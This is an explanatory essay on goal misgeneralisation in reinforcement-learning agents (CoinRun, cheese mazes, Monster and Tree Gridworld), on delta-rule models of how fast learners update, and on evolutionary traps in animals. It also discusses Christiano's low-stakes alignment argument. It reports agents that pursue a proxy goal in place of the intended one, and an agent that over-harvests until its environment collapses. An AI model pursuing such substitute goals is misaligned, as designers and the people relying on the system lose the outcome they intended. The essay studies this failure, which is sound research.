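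Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that the coin did not attract them at all. When they trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to find it anywhere. In both experiments, modest variation in the coin's position was enough to teach agents to find it, even though 100,000 varied levels with the coin in one place were not.

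In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the coin with cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a square region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Recovery was slower than in CoinRun, perhaps because cheese a few squares from the corner is still easy to find from there, so heading for the corner adds few steps.

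In the second maze experiment, training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random each time so that location could not serve as a cue. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This preference counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. If they wanted it to seek yellow things, it generalised correctly, and its training was consistent with both goals.

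Keys and Chests is a less clear case, since the cue was never a perfect substitute for the goal. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that focused on finding keys did well. The test reversed this ratio. The agent took detours to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

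In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, also from 2022, an agent's own success can break the link between a cue and its goal. The same is true in their Tree Gridworld, where an agent fells trees faster than they regrow. Monster Gridworld has a 14 by 14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets a reward of +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it has a shield, the collision instead destroys both the monster and the shield, with no penalty. The best strategy is to collect shields while any monsters remain, then collect apples once the monsters are gone.

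The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience of a board without them. After destroying the monsters, these agents kept collecting shields, even though no agent was ever rewarded for picking one up. The failure was partial, since they still collected some apples, though fewer than agents trained on 200 steps. Training on 100 steps was enough to remove the problem.

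These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Does the agent really prefer colour?

Later work has changed the interpretation of the yellow line experiment. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They noticed that the original game shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew both objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

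The result changed when they replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now chose the line and others still chose the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed used for training. The format of the pictures seems to explain this. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that uses the green grid can easily detect a green line but may miss a red one.

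To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked whether the agents that preferred green lines to red lines also had the strongest preference for yellow gems over red lines. They did, but the relationship explained only 56% of the variation, so the choice of grid does not fully explain the agents' preferences. One agent ranked a green line above a red line and a red line above a yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

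*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference in a larger range of training tasks, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one target and some with two in sequence. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Preferences from the first target also persisted after training on the second.

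The 89% result covers only one game and one way of drawing its objects, so it is poor evidence that reinforcement learning favours colour in general. It still shows that training can leave open which cue the agent follows.

Brown and Young's agents were also surprisingly consistent in their choices between objects. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent and predicted that the agent would usually choose the higher-scoring object. These predictions were right for about 90% of pairs that they had not used to calculate the scores. Training did not require this consistency. Stable goals could explain it, but so could a simpler mechanism in which an agent moves towards whichever object most strongly activates its visual filters.

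### What did the agents learn?

Several rules could explain what the CoinRun agent did, including moving right and going to the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested these two explanations by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, but this one passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but this test suggests that the location did not guide it.

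The agent's two parts, the actor and the critic, had learned different cues. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and training adjusts the actor towards actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept the agent moving.

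The designers rewarded reaching the coin, but the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and the actor moved right. Predicting the system's behaviour from the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer. Even if the critic had correctly valued reaching the coin, the actor might not have pursued it.

A policy that only pressed the right-hand key would be a reflex, but the CoinRun agent also had to time its jumps and avoid enemies in levels it had never seen. A list of its responses to every arrangement of obstacles would be very long, while the goal "get as far right as possible" is short. By the reasoning Orseau and colleagues apply to AlphaGo, it is better described as an agent pursuing that goal than as a set of reflexes, though nobody has calculated the probabilities for the two descriptions.

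Looking inside a network gives more direct evidence. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of roughly 5,000 test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, so it had not simply replaced one goal with another. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close, and the researchers could predict its choice 82% of the time from three measures of distance.

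About halfway through the network, the activity of 11 out of 128 channels followed the position of the cheese. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze changed the agent's most likely next move in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Changing just one of the 32,768 activity values at that layer could also send the agent towards a chosen spot, although this did not work for every spot.

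These findings show that the network met Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal. It already encoded the cheese's location and could go there without any tuning, so a lack of ability does not explain its trips to the corner. It is less clear whether the network had goals. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals depending on context, but an attraction that grows stronger as the cheese gets closer could also be a reflex.

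A readable policy can settle the question. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. One agent learned to cross a small room containing lava and consistently reached the goal, which was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had learned to keep an empty cell on its left, which in that room meant following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava, but had not learned to go around it.

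Marton predicted from the tree that the agent would fail in other rooms. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. Unreadable policies failed in the same way, but their training results would have given no warning. After retraining on rooms with random layouts, the tree-based agent learned to recognise the goal and walk to it.

Marton presents this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, but it fits neither definition well, and "capability failure" is a better label. Orseau and colleagues' test classifies behaviour like wall-following as that of a device. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the system performs almost perfectly. The stuck agent still avoids lava, but so would an agent that never moved. The retraining shows that a tree can represent the right policy, but not that a little tuning would have produced it. The case also shows that a reflex can look like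 the pursuit of a goal as long as the environment stays the same.

### Goals that agree throughout training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain formally why correct feedback alone can't prevent these failures. Let U be the score that designers use in training and Ũ a different score. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between them if exactly the same policies are best for U and Ũ under every set of conditions that occurs in training. The scores diverge substantially if, under some other conditions, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U.

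In CoinRun, for example, let U be 1 if the agent touches the coin and Ũ be 1 if it reaches the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is always at the end, any policy that is best for one is best for the other. If the coin is moved to the middle, an agent can reach the end only by missing the coin, because touching it ends the level. Every policy that is best for Ũ therefore scores zero on U.

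Suppose that a training procedure might produce any agent that is optimal under the training conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the procedure may produce an agent that goal-misgeneralises. This is because an agent that pursues U under the training conditions and Ũ everywhere else is optimal in training, so even perfect feedback can't rule it out.

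The result shows what may happen, but not how probable it is. Real training procedures also favour some optimal agents over others. An inductive bias towards the intended goal would make the failure less likely, and the bias towards simple or salient cues makes it more likely.

The definition of ambiguity is also stricter than the experiments require. The CoinRun agents improved greatly once 2% of levels had a misplaced coin, which makes the best policies for U and Ũ differ. But the maze agents kept using the corner after it became an imperfect cue, and the shield collectors in Monster Gridworld had some experience that counted against their rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about agents that lose too little reward for training to correct them fits those two cases better.

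### Which outdated cues qualify

An agent that scores badly in a new environment may be pursuing a substitute goal, which is goal misgeneralisation, or it may have broken down. To tell which, researchers also need to measure how well the agent does on the suspected substitute goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in their mazes. Researchers can classify most of the cases so far with these two measurements.

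| Case | What happens when the link breaks | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Avoids enemies and runs past the coin | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Maze with cheese near the corner | Often goes to the corner, though it can find the cheese | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Keys and Chests, Monster Gridworld | Collects keys or shields it doesn't need, but still earns some reward | Partial goal misgeneralisation |
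| Maze with a yellow line | Goes to a yellow gem | Goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines |
| Decision tree in the lava room | Follows the wall and gets stuck | Capability failure |
| X-ray classifier that recognises the hospital | Predicts pneumonia from the hospital's usual rate | Depends on the definition |

Whether the X-ray classifier's error counts as goal misgeneralisation is disputed because the classifier only produces labels. Shah and colleagues suggest that such a system can be interpreted as having the goal of detecting the hospital, and they treat a classifier that detects snow instead of wolves in the same way. Langosco and colleagues restrict their definition to reinforcement learning, partly because it is hard to separate goals from abilities in a system that only labels pictures. A single label doesn't show a system overcoming obstacles to reach a goal.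 The broader definition allows these errors to be called goal misgeneralisation, but this adds little to calling them shortcuts.

The factory model that stops healthy machines because their bearings run hot also doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation. A one-line rule describes everything it does, even though its cue is outdated and its mistakes are expensive.

Neither group wrote its definition for animals, but the same questions apply to them. The juvenile penguins look like a case of goal misgeneralisation, with natural selection in place of training. They swim purposefully to cold green water from many different starting points, and they feed successfully where that water still holds young anchovies, so their skills are intact. The mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt are closer to the thermostat, because the rule "lay eggs where the light is horizontally polarised" describes their behaviour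 as briefly as any goal would. Ecologists call both cases evolutionary traps, because that term depends on the harm caused by following a cue, not on how skilfully the animal follows it.

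## How fast must a learner update to keep up with its environment?

A learned cue that has stopped tracking its goal does harm only while the learner keeps using it. How long that lasts depends on how fast the link between cue and goal changes and how fast the learner revises its use of the cue. An update-rate mismatch occurs when the link changes faster than the learner revises that use.

One adjustable number is enough to show how a mismatch arises. Let w be the learner's estimate of the cue's reliability, between 0 and 1. After each trial, the learner sees an outcome, which is 1 if acting on the cue serves the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and moves w part of the way towards it:

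w ← w + a(outcome − w)

This is the delta rule, the same weight update as in the earlier worked example, with a single input fixed at 1. The update rate a ranges from 0, where the learner ignores new outcomes, to 1, where it remembers only the latest one. Suppose the learner also has an alternative that works half the time, so it acts on the cue while w is above 0.5. Suppose too that it observes every outcome, even on trials when it doesn't act on the cue. Real learners often miss that feedback, which can make a bad shortcut last much longer.

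### After the link breaks

Suppose the cue has always worked, so that w = 1, and then stops working for good. Every outcome is now 0, so each trial multiplies w by (1 − a), and after n trials

w = (1 − a)ⁿ

The learner is wrong on every trial until w falls to 0.5 or less, which takes about 0.69/a trials when a is small. With a = 0.1, w is 0.53 after six trials and 0.48 after seven, so the learner makes seven mistakes. With a = 0.01 it makes 69, and with a = 0 it keeps making them indefinitely because w never changes.

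Many links come and go. If this one switches off and on every 50 trials, the slow learner is still acting on the cue when the first break ends. Over many switches, each learner settles into a repeating pattern:

| Update rate a | Wrong trials in the first break | Wrong trials in each break, once settled | Share of all trials wrong, once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 7 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 22 | 44% |
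| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The slow learner's drop from 50 trials to 22 overstates its improvement. Its estimate now swings between 0.38 and 0.62 and no longer gets near 1, so it has less to unlearn when the link breaks. It also wastes 22 trials each time the link returns, because it keeps ignoring a cue that works again. Overall, it is wrong on 44% of trials, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Whether an update rate is fast or slow depends on how often the environment changes. If the link switches every five trials, the learner with a = 0.1 is wrong on three trials out of five, which is worse than guessing. By the time it has revised its estimate, the link is about to switch back.

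### The price of speed

In these examples outcomes don't depend on chance, so the best learner has a = 1 and makes only one mistake after each switch. But if a cue works 70% of the time, a learner with a = 1 abandons it after every failure, and so ignores a good cue on 30% of trials.

To see how the update rate affects this, write the delta rule as w ← (1 − a)w + a × outcome, and let s² be the variance of the outcomes. If each outcome is independent of the ones before, the variance V of the estimate settles where one more update leaves it unchanged:

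V = (1 − a)²V + a²s²

which gives V = s² × a/(2 − a). For a = 0.1, the estimate has about 5% of the variance of the outcomes, and for a = 0.01 it has 0.5%. A cue that works 70% of the time has s² = 0.21. The estimate of the learner with a = 0.1 then has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and it falls below 0.5 on roughly one trial in thirty. With a = 0.01 this practically never happens.

The same result is a special case of a formula in Khodadadian's *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026), which also covers noise that persists from one trial to the next. If the noise on neighbouring trials has a correlation of 0.5, the variance at a = 0.1 is 2.6 times as large as with independent noise, and a run of bad luck looks much like a broken link between cue and goal.

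A learner therefore has to trade noise against lag. Suppose that the cue's reliability slides by 0.001 per trial. The estimate settles at a distance of 0.001/a behind the truth, because only at that distance does each update cover as much ground as the reliability loses. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag. If s² is 0.25, the largest value possible for yes-or-no outcomes, the errors are:

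| Update rate a | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0100 | 0.0113 |
| 0.025 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.0048 |
| 0.1 | 0.0132 | 0.0001 | 0.0133 |

The middle rate is close to the best for this amount of drift. The best rate would be about four times as high if the reliability drifted eight times as fast, and half as high if the variance of the outcomes were eight times as large.

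The same trade-off applies to models with many weights. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, studied stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on a few examples at a time, when the best weights keep changing. They assume a bowl-shaped loss, where the error has a single lowest point and rises steadily around it. Their upper limit on the error has one part that fades with training, one from noise that grows with the step size, and one from drift that grows as the step size shrinks. No step size removes both the noise and drift parts. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) likewise describes these two parts as irreducible for a constant step size.

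Cutler and colleagues also found that when drift is slow compared with noise, it helps to start with large steps and shrink them, but only to the best size for tracking. If the steps shrank to zero, the model could not follow any later change.

Khodadadian proves that, for a single moving quantity with normally distributed noise and a moderate amount of movement, a well-chosen constant learning rate comes within a constant factor of the smallest possible worst-case error, even when compared with methods that can look at future observations. Choosing that rate requires knowing how noisy the outcomes are and how much the target will move. To avoid this requirement, Khodadadian proposes running several learners at different rates and giving more weight to those that have done well. The combination does almost as well as its best learner, but judging the learners requires extra unbiased readings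 of the current target.

### When the learner causes the change

In the Tree Gridworld of Shah and colleagues, the agent's own progress breaks the link between cue and goal, whereas in the delta-rule examples the link breaks on a schedule independent of the learner.

The board is a 10 by 10 grid that starts with ten trees. The agent earns +1 for each tree it chops down. When n trees are left, and n is less than ten, the probability that a new one appears at the next step is

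max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

This is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop freely when trees are plentiful and hold back when they are scarce.

The agent ran in 256 copies of the board at once. It never stopped learning, and nobody reset the boards. At first it moved at random and seldom hit a tree, so most boards stayed full. As it improved, its reward rose. Until then it had chopped too slowly to deplete the trees, so chopping faster had always earned more reward, and its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well.

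Then the agent's reward collapsed. To see why, Shah and colleagues saved its policy at various stages and measured how strongly it pursued trees, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 1 is a policy that always heads for trees. Around the peak in reward, the agent still pursued trees when only one to three remained. It cleared most of the boards completely and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last three trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end it ignored trees until at least seven were standing, and the boards usually held between six and nine. They plotted one run chosen at random and saw the same pattern in the others. When they set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent still destroyed the forest and never recovered.

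The cue here is a standing tree, and the action is chopping it. Chopping was linked to long-run reward only while the agent was bad at it, and the agent got better at chopping faster than it learned to hold back. Continual learning ended the failure but did not prevent it.

The long delay probably has to do with how little the agent can learn from an empty board. Each empty board grows one new tree per million steps, so 256 of them together produce a tree about every 3,900 steps. If the agent chops it at once, that board is empty again. To learn the benefits of restraint, the agent has to leave one of these rare trees standing long enough for others to grow.

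A higher update rate might not have saved the forest, because the agent would have learned both to chop trees well and to hold back sooner. Shah and colleagues did not report varying the rate, so the experiment leaves this open.

Cutler and colleagues extend their guarantees to learners that change their own data, such as a lender whose decisions alter its customers' credit scores. But the learner then tracks an equilibrium, a setting that is best for the data it produces but not necessarily best overall. The guarantees also require the data to respond smoothly to the learner's decisions, whereas in Tree Gridworld, chopping the last tree cuts the chance of regrowth by a factor of almost 90,000.

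### A population that adapted quickly and died out

Adapting quickly can also cause trouble, although Tree Gridworld might suggest that the problem is correcting too slowly. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow, on a cattle ranch in Carson City, Nevada. The butterflies, which have one generation a year, adapted quickly to a new plant, and this made them vulnerable.

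The butterflies originally laid their eggs on blue-eyed Mary, a native plant that often dries up before the caterpillars have finished feeding. Ranching brought a European weed, the narrow-leaved plantain, to Nevada more than a century ago, according to UT Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*. The caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain, but the plant stayed green. Of the young that researchers followed in 1982, 24% survived from egg to the second caterpillar stage on plantain, compared with 4% on blue-eyed Mary.

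Natural selection therefore favoured females that preferred plantain. The researchers tested preference by offering each captured female the two plants in turn and recording which she would accept. About 7% preferred plantain in 1982, about 50% in 1990, and all of those tested in 2005 and 2007. The change was at least largely genetic. When the researchers raised the offspring of butterflies caught in 1983 and 1990 in a laboratory, feeding both groups the native plant, the 1990 line preferred plantain significantly more than the 1983 line.

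In late 2005 the ranch changed hands and the cattle left. Without grazing, grass grew up around the plantains, and by March 2007 it surrounded 96% of them. Edith's checkerspots need warmth. On exposed plantains, the air where females lay their eggs was about 13°C warmer than the surrounding air, but on plantains in grass it was only 6°C warmer. The researchers found no butterflies, eggs or caterpillars in 2008, 2009, 2010 or 2012.

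Plantain had been a reliable cue for decades. It stopped being one within two years, but the females kept choosing it. Blue-eyed Mary still grew in the dry scrub at the edge of the meadow, where grass surrounded only about a tenth of the plants. Singer and Parmesan conclude that the population would probably have survived if some of its members had kept using blue-eyed Mary.

The share of the population that preferred plantain took eight generations to rise from 7% to 50%, but the dangerous period lasted only about two. By 2008 the flush of grass had faded, and more than 80% of the plantains were in the open again. Even if the population could have reversed its preference as fast as it acquired it, it would have been too slow. It may also have lost the ability to reverse it at all. The delta rule can move w down from 1 as easily as up from 0, but natural selection works only when individuals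 differ, and the researchers could no longer find a female that preferred the native plant.

A population that adapted more slowly would have kept more of those females as insurance, but it might not have lasted until 2005. A severe frost in January 1988 reduced the butterflies to a small sheltered patch where blue-eyed Mary did not grow, and plantain may have kept them alive. Singer and Parmesan leave this open, because the survivors could have fed on the native plant as caterpillars and gathered in the patch afterwards for its nectar.

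Tests spread over 25 years give strong evidence that the butterflies' preference changed. The cause of the extinction is less certain. The researchers infer it from the timing and from the disappearance of other warmth-loving butterflies when grazing stopped, and they took their temperature readings in 2015, years after the extinction. Singer and Parmesan had warned of the danger in print in 1993, twelve years before the cattle left, which supports the explanation. The case covers only one population. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer mentions it as one of six diet changes in Edith's checkerspots over 50 years of study.

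In 2013 and 2014, butterflies that fed only on blue-eyed Mary recolonised the meadow. The plantain is still there, so the sequence could happen again.

### How fast can a population follow?

Evolutionary biologists have a general theory of how populations track a changing environment. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews models in which the trait value that selection favours, such as a particular laying date, changes over time. If the favoured value changes at a steady rate, the population hardly responds at first. Selection becomes stronger as the population falls further behind, until the population evolves as fast as the favoured value changes. The population then lags by a constant amount, just as the delta-rule learner lags behind a sliding reliability by 0.001/a.

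This distance, however, can drive the population extinct. The further the average individual is from the best value, the fewer offspring it leaves, and if that number falls below one, the population shrinks. A smaller population loses genetic variation, so it evolves more slowly and falls further behind. Above a critical rate of change, the population therefore eventually goes extinct. This critical rate is proportional to the trait's genetic variance and to the square root of the population's maximum growth rate.

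After a single sudden change, a population can shrink for a while and still recover, as long as it started large enough and the change was not too big. Under steady change, it has to keep replacing itself the whole time.

Biologists measure the speed of evolution in standard deviations of the trait per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski judge that sustainable rates rarely exceed 0.1. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) reported a lower estimate in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species, in a steadily changing environment for up to 240,000 generations. Half of the populations died out within 141 generations, and only 5.1% survived to the end. The survivors evolved at a median of about 0.03 standard deviations per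 generation, or 0.02 after an adjustment for their unusually high supply of new mutations.

Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain a rate of evolution no higher than 0.02 to 0.04. Faster evolution is common over short periods, but it doesn't last. In twelve wild populations followed for more than twenty generations, the median rate was 0.0185. The checkerspots' rapid change of diet is consistent with this, since it lasted about 25 generations and went in one direction.

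Long-lived species are worse off because the limit is per generation. Pagel and colleagues found a median shift of 0.022 standard deviations a year in 25 bird populations that now breed or migrate earlier in the year. If a generation lasts two to four years, the shift is 0.044 to 0.088 standard deviations per generation, which is above the range they consider sustainable.

These limits apply to genetic change in a single trait. Many animals also adjust within their own lifetimes, which is much faster. Warming has mistimed the breeding of great tits, and one model predicts that they could tolerate warming of nearly 0.5°C a year with this flexibility and only 0.028°C without it. But flexible animals still need cues to adjust in the right direction, and Kopp and Matuszewski cite a model in which strong flexibility makes extinction more likely when the cues are unreliable.

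The kind of environmental change matters as well as the speed of updating. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, simulated migratory birds whose preference for a habitat passes from parent to offspring with small random changes. In one version, the birds' best habitat became deadly but looked the same. In the other, an equal area of previously useless land became deadly but looked like good habitat. The birds died out more often in the first version, though many populations in both versions escaped the trap by evolving. Part of the difference comes from the design, since only the first version takes away the birds' best breeding ground. Real traps also differ in this way. African penguins lost good feeding grounds, whereas mayflies that lay eggs on roads still have their ponds.

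Slower change can even be more dangerous. Chaturvedi and Chatterjee (2025), in *Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments*, modelled populations living in two environments, one fixed and one moving. At first the best trait is a compromise that shifts with the moving environment. Once the two environments are too far apart, no compromise works, and the best trait can jump back to suit the fixed one. Under some conditions, populations died out below a certain rate of change and survived above it. This happens only when the moving environment is harsher than the fixed one and there is a particular balance between the two, so it may be rare in nature. The model is a theoretical counterpart to the checkerspots, which followed one plant until they could no longer fall back on the other.

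### Is continued training enough?

Developers can retrain an AI system far more often than natural selection can change a butterfly species. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this retraining handles distribution shift as long as no small number of decisions matters much. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly until its developers have trained it on the new cases. If each decision matters little, the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm overall.

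Christiano makes this precise with two quantities. The stakes, ρ, are the most that one decision can gain or lose, counting its later consequences but assuming that the system behaves well from then on. The delay, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with its experience. The most damage it can do before retraining takes effect is then about ρk. The aim is that over T decisions the system loses no more, compared with a system that does what people intend, than some constant times

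ρk√T

This total keeps growing, but the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a constant of 1, the average is 1 after ten thousand decisions, which is no guarantee. After a million decisions it is 0.1, and after a hundred million it is 0.01.

Because ρ already counts later consequences, the total loss is the sum of the losses from single decisions, so training only has to make each decision good on its own. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom), a standard theorem guarantees that the total loss of stochastic gradient descent exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most an amount proportional to √T. Christiano accepts that neural networks don't have convex losses but expects something similar to hold anyway, because whatever training can't find will be missing from both well-behaved and badly behaved models.

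The delta rule shows why it matters that the theorem compares a learner only with the "best fixed model". The learner with a = 0.1, facing the link that switches every 50 trials, keeps making 14 mistakes per hundred trials indefinitely. This happens even though the stakes and the delay are both low, since each mistake adds only 1 to the loss and the learner updates after every trial. After a million trials it has made 140,000 mistakes, while √T is only 1,000. This is consistent with the theorem, because the only fixed rules here are to always act on the cue or never to, and both fail half the time. The learner easily beats both, but its error rate never gets closer to that of a rule that switches when the link does.

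Cutler and colleagues describe a bound for this harder comparison that is proportional to √(T(1 + C)), where C is the total distance that the best answer moves. If the world changes a few times and then settles, C stops growing and the loss per decision still shrinks towards zero. If the world keeps changing at a steady pace, C and the bound both grow in proportion to T.

Christiano's partial answer is that a fixed model can respond differently to different inputs, so it need not fail when a change shows up in the input. If a light came on whenever the link was broken, one fixed rule would cover both conditions. The argument is weakest when a link breaks but the inputs look the same, as happened with the penguins. Christiano also compares the system with a well-behaved model of similar ability, which a hidden change would presumably mislead as well. This comparison suits Christiano's purpose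 of separating the problem of finding a good training objective from the rest of alignment, but the people who rely on the system bear the consequences of its mistakes whether or not a well-behaved model would have made them too.

Low stakes are also hard to recognise, because ρ includes later consequences that the immediate reward doesn't show. In Tree Gridworld every chop earns +1, but chopping one of ten trees loses almost nothing in the long run, while chopping the last one means waiting a million steps on average for another, and forfeits up to about 290,000 trees that a careful agent could have harvested in that time. With no regrowth, the loss grows for as long as the agent runs. Tree Gridworld is thus a high-stakes environment, and Christiano's argument doesn't apply to it. But the agent reached the last tree through a series of nearly harmless chops that looked the same and earned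 the same reward.

The delay matters as much as the stakes. For a language model with fixed weights, k has no limit until somebody retrains it. The argument also assumes a training signal that scores each decision correctly, but some decisions have consequences that take years to appear. Christiano does not claim that low stakes make a system safe without such a signal. Even if every big change had to happen slowly, things could still get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand", and retraining on scores from people who can't recognise the harm would not correct it.

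## Why does a shortcut survive experience that contradicts it?

The delta-rule learner sees the outcome of every trial and adjusts its estimate each time, so it eventually stops acting on a cue that no longer works. Real learners can take far longer, and some never stop. Often they don't get evidence that the cue has stopped working, or they get it in a form they can't use. Even new training that rewards something else can add a new rule without removing the old one.

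### Four steps of learning

In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, Greggor and colleagues (2019) argue that a trapped animal often can't learn its way out. Ecologists often expect it to, because almost all animals can learn. But the paper divides learning from experience into four steps, each of which can fail. The animal has to perceive a cue, respond to it, experience an outcome, and adjust its behaviour to fit that outcome.

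The simplest failure of perception is that the animal can't detect the cue. In muddy water, fathead minnows don't see new predators well enough to learn to respond to them. An animal can also detect a cue but disregard it because it was uninformative in the past. Some birds ignore winter temperature and time their breeding by day length because they evolved where a warm winter did not predict an early spring.

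The second step, the response, determines what the animal can learn. If the animal avoids something, it doesn't find out whether the thing was any good.

At the third step, the animal may be gone before the outcome occurs. Female frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs. If a warmer climate dries the pond early and the tadpoles die, a mother that has left has no way to find out, so she is unlikely to choose a deeper pond next time. A delay can have the same effect even if the animal suffers the outcome itself. Male house finches prefer to feed near sick birds, and a finch that falls ill later will have trouble connecting the illness with where it fed. Trains can cause the opposite problem by arriving too soon after the first warning for an animal to respond.

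A shortcut can survive because it brings an immediate reward even while it harms the larger goal. Cape gannets and other seabirds learn to follow fishing boats and eat the waste thrown overboard. The adults get an easy meal, but the food is unsuitable for their chicks. A gannet that learned only from its own meals would become more inclined to follow boats with every trip, even as its breeding suffered.

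An animal can't learn from an error that kills it, or from a choice it makes only once. Insects that lay their eggs in one place and then die have no second attempt. Natural selection can still reduce such errors, but only over generations. An animal can sometimes learn from a milder version of the same danger. Northern quolls, small marsupial predators, can die from eating a large cane toad, a poisonous species introduced to Australia. A quoll that eats a small toad and survives will avoid large ones afterwards.

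The last step can fail even when the animal has seen the outcome. If an option has always been unreliable but good on average, a series of bad results looks like bad luck. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect. Suppose a feeding place has food on only one visit in five, but plenty of it. Ten empty visits in a row then have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even if nothing has changed. If the place had always had food, one empty visit would be enough to show a change. The African penguins may have this difficulty too, because shoals move around even in good years, so a few days without fish are weak evidence of a change. This is speculation, since the tracking data show where the birds swam but not what they could have learned there.

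The difficulty of adjusting also depends on what has to change. In reversal learning, an animal keeps using the same cues but has to swap its responses to them. For example, if farmers start spraying a crop it eats, it has to learn to avoid that crop. Honeybees and primates can both learn reversals. This is easier for animals that can suppress a habit, remember earlier swaps, and occasionally try the option they have been avoiding. Set shifting, in which the animal must switch to a different kind of cue, is harder. Great tits would have to do this to time their breeding by temperature instead of day length.

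The individual cases in Greggor and colleagues' review are better supported than its general predictions. Little is known, for instance, about how often wild animals switch from one kind of cue to another. The four steps are still useful for working out where a particular learner, animal or machine, gets stuck.

### Options a learner stops trying

Avoidance protects itself from correction, and a small change to the delta rule shows how. Take the learner with an update rate of 0.1, a cue that works 70% of the time, and an alternative that works half the time. The learner starts with an accurate estimate of the cue's reliability, w = 0.7, and acts on the cue while w is above 0.5. Four failures in a row bring the estimate down to

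0.7 × 0.9⁴ = 0.46

and the learner switches to the alternative. A run of four failures comes up about once in 175 trials on average, so this will probably happen before long.

If the learner still saw what the cue would have led to, w would soon climb back above 0.5. But if it sees the outcome only when it acts on the cue, w stays at 0.46 permanently. The learner then keeps choosing an option that works 50% of the time over one that works 70% of the time, and it never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. A learner that overrates the cue, by contrast, keeps using it, sees it fail, and gives it up.

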